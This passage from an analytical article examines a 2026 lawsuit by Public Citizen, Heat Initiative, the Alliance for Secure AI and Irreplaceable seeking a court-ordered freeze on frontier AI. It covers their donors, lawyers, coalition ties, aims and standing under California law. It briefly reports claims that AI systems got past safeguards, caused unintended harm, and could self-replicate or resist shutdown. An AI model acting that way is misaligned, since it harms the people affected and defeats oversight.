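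The two organisations also give each other money. In 2024 the foundation gave the plaintiff $475,000 for research and education by Congress Watch, its lobbying arm, and in 2025 the plaintiff gave the foundation $50,000, according to Grantable. Adding their budgets together would therefore count some money twice.

### How a donor to Heat Initiative can stay unnamed

Heat Initiative started with $2 million from donors that included the Children's Investment Fund Foundation and the Oak Foundation, as the *New York Times* first reported. The Intercept's *New Group Attacking iPhone Encryption Backed by U.S. Political Dark-Money Network* (2023) reported that the money came through the Hopewell Fund. Heat Initiative's website said in its terms of use that Hopewell owned and operated the site. Kevin Liao, the group's spokesman, confirmed that Hopewell was its "fiscal sponsor", an established charity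 that receives donations for a project with no tax exemption of its own. Hopewell's board also served as Heat Initiative's, and the group had two employees, Sarah Gardner and Lily Rhodes.

Suppose the Oak Foundation gave $500,000 of the $2 million. (The amount is invented, because the size of each gift isn't public.) The money would have moved like this:

1. The Oak Foundation pays $500,000 to Hopewell and asks it to spend the money on Heat Initiative.
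2. Hopewell reports the gift to the Internal Revenue Service. It removes the donor's name from the public copy of its return, where the $500,000 is part of one large total. In 2023 that total was $152.2 million, according to InfluenceWatch's *Heat Initiative*, a profile from a conservative research group.
3. Hopewell pays Heat Initiative's staff and buys its advertisements. Heat Initiative is legally part of Hopewell, so there is no grant from one organisation to another for Hopewell to report. The money disappears into its overall spending on salaries and services.

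A reader who starts with Heat Initiative can therefore trace the money only as far as Hopewell. Starting from the donor sometimes works better. American private foundations have to list every grant they make, so a foundation's return would show a payment to Hopewell, though it might not mention Heat Initiative. Wealthy individuals don't file public returns. If one gave directly to Hopewell, neither the donor nor Hopewell would have to make the donor's name public.

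The secrecy is greater than in an ordinary grant between two nonprofits. When the Gold foundation gives money to Public Citizen, Inc., its tax return names the recipient. But an ordinary grant can also hide the original donor. Public Citizen, Inc. received $1 million from the Tides Foundation, which passes on other people's money, and the public can't see whose money it was. It also received $50,000 from the Sixteen Thirty Fund, which, according to The Intercept, belongs to the same network of Democratic-leaning funds as Hopewell.

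Fiscal sponsorship also lets a new group start work without waiting months for its own tax exemption, and many groups with nothing to hide use it. Gardner told The Intercept that Heat Initiative had received no money from governments or law enforcement, but she declined to name its donors. The group also refused to name them to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, and did not answer the outlet's questions about Hopewell. The cryptographer Matthew Green, who opposed scanning iPhones for abuse images, said he was "uncomfortable with anonymous rich people with unknown agendas" promoting the idea.

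The two donors whose names are public gave to a campaign about images of child abuse, not one about AI. The hedge fund manager who founded the Children's Investment Fund Foundation had been an activist investor in Google, which Heat Initiative is now suing. Activist investors usually want changes that raise a company's share price, and a freeze on Google's best AI models might well lower it.

Heat Initiative may have since left Hopewell. InfluenceWatch still described it as a Hopewell project in mid-2025, but the plaintiffs' complaint lists it as a corporation, Heat Initiative, Inc. If it now has its own tax exemption, it will have to file its own returns, which will make its budget public.

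### The Alliance and Irreplaceable

Public records so far contain almost no useful information about the Alliance's money. Granted's *Future Tech Insights Inc*, a database entry under the Alliance's legal name, lists a San Francisco address, a tax exemption received in 2025, and revenue, income and assets of exactly $100,000 each. Those figures are probably placeholders or the bottom of a size band, because an organisation with ten staff that began with a six-figure advertising campaign must have raised far more.

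The Alliance may already have filed its first full return. If its financial year is the calendar year, the 2025 return was due in May 2026, or with the usual extension on 16 November, four days after it sued. Returns can take months to reach public databases, but nonprofits have to show them to anyone who asks. The return would show how much the Alliance raised in 2025, but probably not who gave it.

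The Alliance also has a sister organisation with its own budget, The Alliance for Secure AI Action. Steinhauser signed its *Lobbying Report* (2026) as chief executive in January. The report lists him, Riki Parikh and Caleb Knapp as lobbyists, and all three also worked for the Alliance. They had lobbied Congress on seven bills, including the annual defence bill, three bills on chip exports or chip security, and one requiring employers to report job losses from AI. The sister organisation is probably a 501(c)(4), judging by the word "Action" in its name, and its donors aren't public either. The Alliance's return, when it comes out, will therefore cover only part of what Steinhauser's team raises and spends.

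Irreplaceable calls itself "a people-powered movement" and asks for donations on its website, but that doesn't show how much of its budget comes from small gifts. A group that is organising protests and hiring staff within three months of launching usually has some large backers, because small donors take time to find. But nobody has publicly identified any backers of Irreplaceable.

If Irreplaceable Education Fund began work in August 2026 and uses the calendar year, its first return will be due in May 2027, or November with an extension. An earlier return might exist if the fund is the Humans First charity under a new name. Until a return appears, it isn't possible to say whether "people-powered" describes how the group is funded or only how it wants to campaign.

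### Do wealthy donors worried about AI fund the four groups?

Supporters of the AI industry often say that a few rich people who fear AI pay for most of the warnings about it. Two months before the lawsuit, Crozier (2026) made a version of this charge in the Washington Examiner, writing in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about the harms of AI. The Daily Wire made a related claim about opponents of data centres in *Left-Wing Foreign Billionaires Fund Groups Trying To Cripple AI Infrastructure*, citing the American Energy Institute's finding that foreign billionaires had given more than $39 million to groups that presented themselves as grassroots.

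A small number of donors provide much of the money for work on catastrophic risks from AI, but there is little or no evidence that they fund these four plaintiffs. The largest donor is probably Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

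Irreplaceable has the closest known connection to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. McCoy calls Irreplaceable the successor to Humans First, which the Center for AI Safety reportedly incubated. Open Philanthropy has given the center millions of dollars, so money from the same donors could plausibly have helped Irreplaceable get started. However, incubating a group can mean lending it staff and advice rather than giving it money, Humans First became independent, and there is no known grant from the center or Coefficient Giving to Irreplaceable.

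The Alliance has not said who funds it, and there is no evidence on whether its donors include people who worry about AI causing extinction. It was founded to work on advanced AI, so it probably approached such donors, but that is a guess. OpenAI suspected in 2025 that Elon Musk was behind some of its nonprofit critics, but the Alliance is now suing Musk's company as well.

Although the charge about anonymous wealth fits Heat Initiative well, the one about AI safety does so poorly. The group has had billionaire donors from abroad, but the two known ones gave before it did any significant work on AI. The charges fit Public Citizen least of all. It has been raising money for more than half a century, and its known institutional donors mostly paid for work on democracy, consumer issues and energy.

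Another problem with the Anthropic part of the theory is that Anthropic is the first-named defendant. Its allies would have been paying for a lawsuit to stop the company from building better models just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. That would be a very expensive way to protect a lead, though the idea isn't completely absurd, because a freeze would help whichever company was ahead on 12 November to stay ahead.

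None of the four is known to have directly answered the charge about AI safety donors. Public Citizen points to its rule on corporate and government money, and Irreplaceable points to ordinary supporters. Heat Initiative's 2023 denial covered only governments and the police. The simplest way for the groups to answer would be to list their donors. Some funders make that easier by publishing their grants. Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants*, for example, describes some of that year's grants, including one for "Unmasking AI", a project on the technology's threats to society. But the list is partial, so a group's absence wouldn't prove that the institute hadn't given it money.

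Donors can have good reasons for staying anonymous, such as avoiding harassment or many other requests for money. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to tell the state who their largest donors were, because it burdened the donors' freedom of association. It's still reasonable to ask for more openness from groups that campaign against the hidden influence of rich companies. Knowing who pays for a campaign can help explain why it makes particular claims about AI, though it doesn't settle whether those claims are true.

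### How much the AI industry spends on politics

The companies and their investors have far more money for political campaigns than the four plaintiffs do. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies and executives had given more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry ahead of the midterms. The donors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Some of the money went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but have to name their donors, and the rest went to groups that don't have to name them.

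The best-known super PAC is Leading the Future, which supports federal preemption of state AI laws. It had received more than $50 million by April 2026, according to a letter that the Tech Oversight Project (2026) publicised. The letter's signers urged politicians to reject the super PAC's help, so they had a reason to make it sound powerful, but anyone can check such totals in super PACs' filings.

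The two Public Citizen organisations together spend about $26 million a year, on issues ranging from drug safety to electricity bills in Texas. The industry's $180 million is about seven times that, though it covers more than a year and went mostly towards elections. The $1.1 billion that Public Citizen counted was political spending by Big Tech generally.

The $180 million also includes money from people who want more regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that opposes preemption and supports safety rules (Wikiwand's *Public First Action*). Anthropic, one of the defendants, has therefore funded the side that Public Citizen and the Alliance take on state AI laws.

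The side opposing the industry also keeps some of its donors secret. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised Public First Action for passing at least $5.5 million to super PACs. The super PACs have to report Public First Action as the donor, but nobody has to report who gave it the money. The same method hid most of Heat Initiative's donors, but here it was used for elections.

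### Who pays for the lawsuit?

The plaintiffs haven't said publicly who is paying for the case. The first page of their complaint lists three legal teams: Platkin's firm in New Jersey; Gerstein Harrow, a law firm in Los Angeles; and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit in Washington. Platkin needs the court's permission to appear because he isn't a member of the California bar. Jason Harrow of Gerstein Harrow and Tyler Whitmer of the nonprofit are members.

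The lawyers could be charging their normal fees, charging less or working for free. There will be no damages for them to share, but California courts can order losing defendants to pay the legal fees of plaintiffs who enforced an important right that benefits the public. A firm might take the case hoping for such an award, though this would be a large risk because the claim is untested. The nonprofit's lawyers presumably depend on donations. Its donors would be a good place to look for AI safety money in the lawsuit, but there is no known public list of them.

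Court awards have been a minor source of income for Public Citizen's own lawyers. The foundation received $211,000 from them in 2024–25, about 9% of what its Litigation Group spent. A case against five of the world's richest companies could easily cost millions of dollars if it gets as far as exchanging documents and questioning expert witnesses. If the plaintiffs lose, they will normally have to pay the defendants' court costs, but not their lawyers' fees.

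The four groups could face a much larger bill if they win an early order. In California, plaintiffs who obtain a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case is still going on, generally have to post a bond to compensate the defendants if it turns out that the judge should not have granted the injunction. Campaign Legal Center values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, so even a few months without a new model could plausibly cost the companies billions. Public Citizen, Inc. reported total assets of $7.9 million on its 2025 return. A judge can waive the bond for plaintiffs who can't afford it, but must first consider the possible harm to the defendants. An injunction granted after a full trial requires no bond, so the groups have a financial reason to wait for one even if they believe the danger is urgent.

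## How did the four come together, and what does each want from the suit?

Nobody involved is known to have said who first proposed the lawsuit. Matthew Platkin is the obvious candidate. His firm is listed first on the complaint and published a copy online, and Public Citizen's press release names him as the lawyer who filed it, Bot Mutiny reports. But the nonprofits may have hired him after deciding to sue, as groups often do with well-known lawyers.

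Tyler Whitmer's nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), seems at least as likely to have started it. Whitmer was already fighting OpenAI over its restructuring while Platkin was still attorney general of New Jersey. Irreplaceable is a third possibility, since it had campaigned hardest for a freeze, but all three are inferences.

The lawyers were still working on the complaint just before they filed it. The plaintiffs quote an Anthropic share filing dated 10 November, two days before they sued, and the news reports they cite for four of the incidents appeared between 23 September and 25 October. They probably began serious drafting after the attack on Hugging Face in July, but the legal idea could be older.

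### The lawyers

Platkin often sued technology companies as New Jersey's attorney general, a post he held from 2022 until January 2026. He joined other states in accusing Meta and TikTok of designing products that harm children. In April 2025 he sued Discord, a chat service popular with young people, alleging that it misled parents about its safety features. New Jersey and other states also joined the federal case over Google's advertising technology, in which a judge found in 2025 that Google had built illegal monopolies.

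The Discord case is most like the new one, because Platkin used a general consumer protection law in a state court. He had also used public nuisance law to try to change a product when he sued the gunmaker Glock in December 2024 because criminals could easily convert its pistols into machine guns.

His last known action on AI as attorney general was much milder than a freeze. In December 2025 he and attorneys general from more than 40 states and territories wrote to the leading AI companies about chatbots that encourage users' delusions. They asked for safety tests and independent audits.

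Jason Harrow, of the small firm Gerstein Harrow, has a record of bringing ambitious cases on untested theories. In 2020 he argued before the Supreme Court that members of the Electoral College may vote for whomever they like, and lost. His firm later sued people behind cryptocurrency projects that had no company in charge. After hackers stole about $55 million from users of one such project, bZx, the firm argued that holders of its voting tokens were legally partners and shared responsibility for the loss. A federal judge let that claim go forward in 2023. The AI case similarly applies an old doctrine to a new technology.

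Whitmer, a former commercial litigator, supplies the coalition's specialist knowledge of AI companies. In April 2025 he helped write *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter against OpenAI's plan to free its business from its nonprofit's control. The signers, who included former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. They argued that OpenAI had promised to develop AI for humanity's benefit and that no sum of money could compensate the nonprofit for losing control over how that was done.

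OpenAI announced the next month that the nonprofit would keep control, and the two states added safety conditions in October. Whitmer and his allies got much of what they wanted, though the attorneys general had their own concerns and other groups, including Public Citizen, were also pressing them.

LASST was also among the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed that year, a tactic the Alliance for Secure AI criticised in October 2025. So at least two of the plaintiffs had publicly sided with Whitmer a year before he helped represent them. They would certainly have known about him, though that doesn't prove they were working together.

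### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The clearest earlier link between the groups is a joint statement of principles from March 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which coordinated it, invited religious groups, labour unions, conservatives and progressives to write it in a series of workshops. They approved the final text at a meeting in New Orleans. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, the institute's announcement, counted 33 principles under five themes, including keeping humans in charge and making AI companies accountable. (Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, counted 34.)

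Public Citizen was the only one of the four plaintiffs that Hardin named in March. But by 19 September, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) carried the logos of more than 40 organisations, including Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and LASST. It's unclear when each signed. Irreplaceable wasn't on the list, and it didn't exist under that name until August.

The signers want superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public supports building it. They also oppose designs that let AI systems improve themselves autonomously, copy themselves or resist shutdown. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Dawn that companies were openly trying to build a superintelligence that "by definition, can replace every human job".

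The second part of the order the plaintiffs want would stop AI systems from autonomously running AI research, and is close to the declaration's principle on self-improvement. The first part goes much further than the declaration, which would let a company keep releasing stronger models as long as it avoided superintelligence and the banned designs.

The declaration is the only known sign before November that Heat Initiative would support limits on AI development itself. As a child safety group, it may have signed because one of the principles forbids companies to exploit children through emotional attachment to AI, and accepted the rest. In the institute's polling, 77% of Americans agreed with that principle and 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI.

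The Alliance's signature is a little surprising because it says it wants the United States to lead in cutting-edge AI. The two positions are compatible if superintelligence is a special case.

The declaration shows that three plaintiffs and one of their lawyers' organisations already agreed about superintelligence. It doesn't show that they were planning a lawsuit, since dozens of other organisations signed it and didn't sue.

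Irreplaceable and Public Citizen had also worked together before, on the October walkout. Heat Initiative and Irreplaceable are linked less directly, through UltraViolet, a women's rights group that joined the walkout, signed the declaration and publicised the protest at Apple's 2026 conference where Sarah Gardner spoke. No earlier joint project between the Alliance and Irreplaceable has come to light.

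### Why the groups say they sued

The title of the joint press release on Public Citizen's website accuses the companies of developing systems that "Proliferate Bioweapons and Cyberattacks". The complaint opens with the same dangers, plus loss of control and human extinction. Neither the title nor the complaint's opening paragraphs mention children, jobs or electricity bills, which had been important parts of the groups' earlier work.

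**Public Citizen** has given the fullest explanation. Sommer (2026) reposted what appears to be an appeal to supporters from its co-presidents, Robert Weissman and Lisa Gilbert. They write that a halt is necessary to protect the public and to preserve humankind's ability to decide how AI shapes its future. They also try to make a case that doesn't depend on predictions of extinction. They say that, "even leaving aside" some of the chief executives' "most grandiose claims", AI systems have already got past safeguards and done harm their developers did not intend.

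This is a sensible argument for a consumer group to make, because someone can accept it without believing that AI might kill everyone. But it supports controlling autonomous agents better than it supports freezing every kind of progress, because a company could cut its agents off from the open internet while continuing to train stronger models. The co-presidents also need the more frightening claims to justify the broader freeze, and they go on to say that AI could cause "devastating and irreversible harm".

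Weissman had written about dangerous uses of AI before. He co-wrote *A.I. Joe*, a February 2024 report on military AI that Branch (2025) cited in testimony to Congress. But Public Citizen's usual complaint was that AI served companies at the public's expense. In an earlier petition to Congress, it said AI "should serve the public—not exploit it" and asked that advances benefit ordinary Americans first.

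**Irreplaceable** hasn't published a comparable explanation of the lawsuit, but its reasons are easy to infer from its campaign. Its home page accuses "a handful of rich and powerful tech executives" of trying to decide the future of civilisation while AI threatens jobs, makes children less safe and raises electricity bills. It says they "openly admit they're building a doomsday machine". The group also hopes for AI that expands creativity and speeds up science, so it is less hostile to AI than the slogan "Freeze AI Now" might suggest.

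It therefore objects mainly to who makes the decisions. Public Citizen's appeal contains the same idea, which may help explain why these two were the first of the four to campaign together for a freeze.

**The Alliance for Secure AI** is not known to have separately stated its reasons for suing. The lawsuit fits Brendan Steinhauser's earlier warnings about security, but he had worried mostly about people misusing AI, while the complaint opens with incidents involving the companies' own systems. The events of summer 2026 may have persuaded the Alliance that the companies were a more urgent danger than it had thought.

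**Heat Initiative's** reasons are the hardest to establish. It may see the suit as another attempt to make technology companies prove their products are safe before selling them. It may also want to prevent more capable versions of the chatbots it studied in 2025. Both explanations fit its history, but neither is documented.

### What would end the freeze?

Public Citizen, at least, doesn't seem to want a permanent halt. The proposed order has no end date, but the group's co-presidents tell supporters that the companies should pause "until enforceable safety standards are in place". Common Dreams reported a similar condition.

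The others have said less. The positions below come from what they published before the suit, and the last column is inference throughout.

| Plaintiff | Earlier aim | What might end a freeze | Settlement it might accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen | Laws to protect consumers, workers and elections | Enforceable safety standards (its own statement) | Binding standards with an outside enforcer |
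| Heat Initiative | Protecting children from technology companies | Unknown | Safety testing before release, with extra protection for children |
| The Alliance | Testing, legal liability and national security | Good evidence that companies can keep advanced AI under control (inferred) | Mandatory outside tests and better containment |
| Irreplaceable | A mass movement for federal rules by 2030 | A law against AI that endangers humanity (inferred) | A pause long enough for Congress to act |

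The groups could come to disagree seriously because some of these conditions are legal and others are technical. Suppose that in 2027 Congress requires independent testing of every frontier model and lets injured people sue. Public Citizen could say that enforceable standards were in place and ask the judge to lift the freeze. The Alliance would have much of what its old platform called for. But researchers might still not know how to keep a superintelligent system under control, so anyone who sued mainly from fear of extinction would have little reason to drop the case.

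If researchers solved the control problem while Congress did nothing, the Alliance might be satisfied, but Public Citizen still wouldn't have the standards it wants. Irreplaceable would probably object too, because a controllable superintelligence could give the executives who own it even more power.

The length of the freeze would depend heavily on which condition applied. Congress could pass a safety law in months if it agreed on one, but President Trump would have to sign it or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. In its original plan, Irreplaceable didn't expect binding rules before 2030. A scientific consensus about controlling superintelligence might take much longer, or never come.

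### Is a new law the real goal?

Public Citizen, the Alliance and Irreplaceable all spent much of 2026 asking for legislation, and their demands are hard to meet without it. A judge can stop a company from doing something, but can't set up a safety agency or give one a budget. These three groups therefore seem to want the court order more as a way to get a law passed than as a substitute for one.

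The suit could be an effective way to get safety standards. The companies can keep building while Congress does nothing. Under a freeze, delay would hurt them, giving them a strong reason to lobby for standards that let them start again. This is an inference about strategy. Weissman has described the suit simply as asking a court to "apply existing law" and freeze development.

The risk for the plaintiffs is that the companies might offer to support a law setting federal standards if it also preempts state laws. Preemption could eliminate both the lawsuit's legal basis and the state rules that Public Citizen and the Alliance have defended. Weissman rejected the White House's framework for such a law in March 2026, calling it a way "to protect Big Tech at the expense of everyday Americans" (Public Citizen's *Trump Releases ‘Disgraceful’ AI Framework to Serve Big Tech*). He would presumably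 reject a weak bargain again, but one with real testing and independent enforcement would be a much harder choice.

A settlement could also divide the groups, because each plaintiff can normally settle its own claims without the others. Meta or Google might, for example, offer Heat Initiative strict age limits on chatbots, which would help children today more than a freeze on future models would. But the other three plaintiffs could continue the suit, so a company would gain little unless it satisfied all four.

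A single defendant might agree to outside testing more readily than to a freeze, which could let its competitors overtake it. Public Citizen and the Alliance had been asking for such testing and could probably accept it if a court could enforce the agreement. Irreplaceable would have more trouble defending that outcome to people who had walked out of class to demand a freeze. There are no reports of settlement talks.

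### Would a freeze hand the lead to China?

Claims Journal notes that this is the Trump administration's usual objection to regulating AI, and Dawn reports that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House have made the same charge against the Future of Life Institute. Neither the administration nor those critics are known to have raised it in response to this suit yet.

People who want to slow AI down also worry that companies can't do it without government help. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, staff at the leading AI companies asked for that help in an open letter. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it might lose ground to less cautious rivals. They said the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

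The plaintiffs are suing five leading American developers together, so under a freeze, Anthropic wouldn't have to worry that OpenAI would keep training while it paused. But Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, aren't defendants. A judge would also need a way to check compliance, perhaps by appointing an outside expert to inspect the companies' training runs.

Public Citizen's co-presidents don't mention China in their appeal. Before the suit, the Alliance gave the plaintiffs' two best answers to the concern that Chinese developers could catch up during a freeze. These were Steinhauser's proposed agreement with China and tighter chip export controls, which would make catching up harder.

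The plaintiffs could also argue that there is no benefit in being first to build something nobody can control. If they are right about the danger, that is a good reply but a partial one, because a Chinese system that escaped control could harm Americans too. A U.S. freeze would reduce the risk only if it slowed the world's most advanced work overall, which it might do for a while, since rivals learn a lot from American models and research.

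The United States would stay ahead of China if the freeze were shorter than the American lead, but probably not if it were open-ended. The groups haven't said what would end the freeze, which also weakens their answer on China.

### Should a judge decide AI policy?

In a separate federal lawsuit brought by a Hawaii resident, OpenAI has already argued that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president rather than judges, according to Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The plaintiff responded that such important decisions should not be left to this president or this Congress, because they had done nothing to regulate AI.

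Hetzscholdt doubts the case for this injunction and finds the existential claims speculative, but he thinks the evidence strengthens the argument for mandatory independent audits and stricter controls on autonomous agents. Public Citizen and the Alliance wanted similar measures before they sued.

Weissman answers that the court only has to apply existing California law. In a statement that Public Citizen's co-presidents quote, Platkin goes further and says it is "patently illegal" to develop and release products that companies know are "unsafe in any respect". That is an exaggeration, because cars, ladders and most medicines are unsafe in some respects, and it's legal to sell them if the danger is reasonable and the buyer gets proper warnings.

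Weissman's version is stronger because legislatures write general laws partly so that judges can apply them to things nobody foresaw. Still, the judge would have to decide how to measure capability and when the danger had passed. Regulators normally make such decisions after consulting experts and the public.

California's lead paint case is an instructive precedent. Several cities and counties sued paint manufacturers, and a judge found that the companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was dangerous. The judge ordered them to pay $1.15 billion to clean it up. In 2017, an appeals court upheld much of that decision but limited it to houses built before 1951. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019, 19 years after the case began.

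So California courts are willing to use nuisance law against an entire industry. But those plaintiffs were public bodies, and the judge was dealing with damage from paint that had been off the market for decades, so nobody had to predict its future effects. The case also took 19 years, which is discouraging for groups that fear a catastrophe soon.

The plaintiffs' best argument for going to court is that the other branches of government have been slow. Eight months before the suit, Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) quoted Rick Claypool of Public Citizen saying that action to protect people from chatbots "must be accelerated". The government has since become more active. According to Bot Mutiny, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and in October it reportedly demanded documents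 about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Swenson notes that the new Democratic majority in Congress may also act. But neither the investigation nor the election has stopped a company from training a stronger model.

Irreplaceable demands that the people determine the future of AI, and a court order is also an odd way to let them do that. Public Citizen would reply that a freeze keeps the choice open until the public can make it, whereas some kinds of AI development might be impossible to reverse. That's reasonable if the freeze is temporary and Congress takes up the question. If Congress did nothing, the judge's order would become the country's AI policy for those five companies.

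### Is the lawsuit mainly publicity?

The defendants or their supporters could easily call this suit a publicity stunt, though no prominent critic is known to have done so. The plaintiffs gave the story to the Associated Press first and filed days after a national election. They called the suit "landmark" in the title of their press release. Public Citizen's appeal ends by asking for donations. The plaintiffs also want an order so sweeping that they must know they could lose.

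Public Citizen openly uses lawsuits for more than winning in court. It says on its website that litigation can "remedy or deter wrongdoing, impact policy and meaningfully slow abuses of power". It also has a long record of serious legal work. Its co-presidents say it has filed 55 suits against the Trump administration since January 2025, so it doesn't need a case against AI companies to get into the news.

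The case could also produce useful information without a freeze. If it survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. They might learn, for example, how many incidents the companies recorded and what their safety staff recommended. Courts often keep such material confidential at first, but some of it usually becomes public before or during a trial.

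So the suit probably has both purposes. Whether the groups ask for a preliminary injunction, despite the risk of a large bond, will be a good indication of how much they want the freeze itself. Asking for one would also force them to present their evidence quickly. As of early December, they were not known to have done so.

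## Do these groups have the right to sue?

At least one of the four groups probably does in a California court. To have standing, the right to bring a case, a group must have suffered a harm that the law recognises, and under the UCL that harm must be financial. Swenson reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of each company's models. News coverage of the suit doesn't name the projects they set aside. California's highest court accepted a claim of this kind in 2023, but a federal court would probably reject it.

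### Why the groups claim a loss

Until 2004, California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) let anyone sue a business on behalf of the general public, even if the business had not harmed them. Critics said lawyers were abusing this to bring frivolous suits against small firms, and voters responded by passing Proposition 64. Since then, private plaintiffs, including nonprofits like these four, have had to show an "injury in fact", meaning a real harm to themselves, and a loss of money or property caused by the practice they are challenging. Public prosecutors don't have to show any loss.

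An organisation must also have suffered the loss itself. Public Citizen says on its website that it sometimes sues "on behalf of our members", but it can't do that here. If an AI agent emptied a member's bank account, the member could sue under the UCL, but Public Citizen could not rely on that member's loss.

Even so, the UCL is an easier route than suing directly over a public nuisance. California normally requires a private plaintiff in a public nuisance suit to show a special injury, different in kind from what everyone else suffers. That would be very hard for groups whose main complaint is a danger to all of humanity.

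### The doctors who sued Aetna

The 2023 case began with a policy that the health insurer Aetna introduced in 2009 to reduce how many patients its network doctors referred to providers outside the network. Doctors who persisted after a warning could be removed from the network. The California Medical Association, which represents more than 37,000 doctors, heard about the policy from its members in 2010 and thought it interfered with their medical judgement. Aetna denied interfering and said that some doctors had been sending patients to facilities in which they had a financial interest.

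The association's staff investigated, published a three-page guide for members, dealt with Aetna on behalf of individual doctors and asked two state regulators to step in. Its general counsel estimated that this took 200 to 250 hours. Staff would otherwise have spent at least some of that time helping members in other ways. In July 2012 the association sued under the UCL.

Aetna argued that the association had lost no money or property, and two lower courts agreed. The Court of Appeal thought the staff had been doing their normal job of supporting members. It reasoned that if this work counted as a loss, any advocacy group could sue over any injury to its members, which Proposition 64 was supposed to prevent.

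The state Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (Justice Evans, 2023). The court reasoned that an organisation has limited staff time, so when it starts an unplanned project it must either take hours from another one or hire more people. Those hours are worth money even if the staff are on fixed salaries, so diverting them counts as a financial loss. The loss doesn't have to be large, and the plaintiff doesn't have to put an exact figure on it.

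Evans drew on an earlier case about locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A." The locks worked, but the buyers had still lost money because they had paid for something they would not otherwise have bought. The medical association had similarly paid for work that would have been unnecessary without Aetna's policy.

Aetna also argued that the association had caused its own expense by choosing to fight the policy. Evans replied that this choice was an entirely foreseeable response. Aetna was threatening doctors, some of them were bound to tell their association, and the association was bound to try to help.

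The court ruled only that there was enough evidence for a trial on whether the association had standing. Eleven years after the association sued, the courts had still not decided whether Aetna's policy was legal.

### What an organisation can't count

Evans set three main limits. The organisation must have a genuine, pre-existing mission, the practice must threaten that mission, and the spending must be separate from the UCL lawsuit and any preparation for it. The last limit prevents a group from giving itself standing just by hiring a lawyer.

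In a 2015 case, a licensed bail agency sued an unlicensed competitor and said it had lost money investigating the competitor. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because the agency had investigated to collect evidence for the suit. In another case that year, an animal protection group had investigated a Napa restaurant that was still serving foie gras despite a state ban, then spent months trying to persuade local authorities to enforce the ban. The court let the group's claim proceed, and Evans cited the decision with approval.

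The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warned of a loophole. A lawyer who wanted to sue travel agencies could found a group for "transparency", hire one employee and, a few weeks later, "divert" that person to writing letters to travel agencies. According to Evans, such a group might well fail because it would struggle to show a sincere purpose apart from suing. A "brief stint of advocacy" unconnected to an earlier mission would probably not be enough. But Evans did not rule out that such a group could sue, or say how long a group must have existed.

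The court also didn't need to decide whether lobbying alone would have been enough, because the medical association had helped individual doctors as well as lobbying regulators. That open question matters more for the four AI plaintiffs, which mostly campaign. The foie gras case helps them because the group in that case was also trying to get the authorities to act.

*Batten down the hatches*, an article by Ball, Billeci and Vogt, who defend companies at the law firm Jones Day, predicted that the decision would bring a "seismic shift" in UCL litigation. No later California ruling is known to have narrowed or extended the test.

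### The stricter federal rule

In June 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) rejected a very similar claim. Four anti-abortion medical associations and several doctors had sued the Food and Drug Administration for relaxing its restrictions on mifepristone, an abortion pill. According to Justia's *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the associations said they had to conduct their own studies, petition the agency and educate the public, which took resources away from other priorities.

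Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for a unanimous court that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against something. Otherwise, he reasoned, any organisation could challenge almost any federal policy it disliked after spending a single dollar opposing it.

The associations had relied on *Havens Realty v. Coleman*, a 1982 case in which a landlord had lied to a Virginia fair housing group's Black employees about which flats were available. Many lower courts had read *Havens* to mean that diverting resources to fight a defendant is itself an injury. Kavanaugh read it much more narrowly, reasoning that the landlord's lies had directly interfered with the group's counselling service for people looking for homes. He compared the group to a shop that sues a manufacturer for supplying it with defective goods.

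In both medical cases, an association published information, lobbied regulators and said it had neglected other work as a result. In California, the time spent on this response can count as the injury. Federal courts require the defendant to have first done something to the organisation itself, and the resources it spends opposing the defendant don't meet that requirement.

The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, described the federal decision as the court abandoning *Havens*. That slightly overstates the change, since the fair housing group would still win today, but the decision quickly affected advocacy groups. In September 2024, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed a Campaign Legal Center case that began with a complaint about Jeb Bush's 2016 presidential campaign, because the group lacked organisational standing. The same month, three judges of the Ninth Circuit,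 the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected diversion claims by voting rights groups in Arizona. The Ninth Circuit later agreed to rehear that case before more judges, which cancelled the first opinion.

The four nonprofits would probably fail the federal test. It would be different if, for example, an AI agent had broken into Public Citizen's computers and disrupted its work, but none of the four is known to have reported anything like that.

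### What if the companies move the case to federal court?

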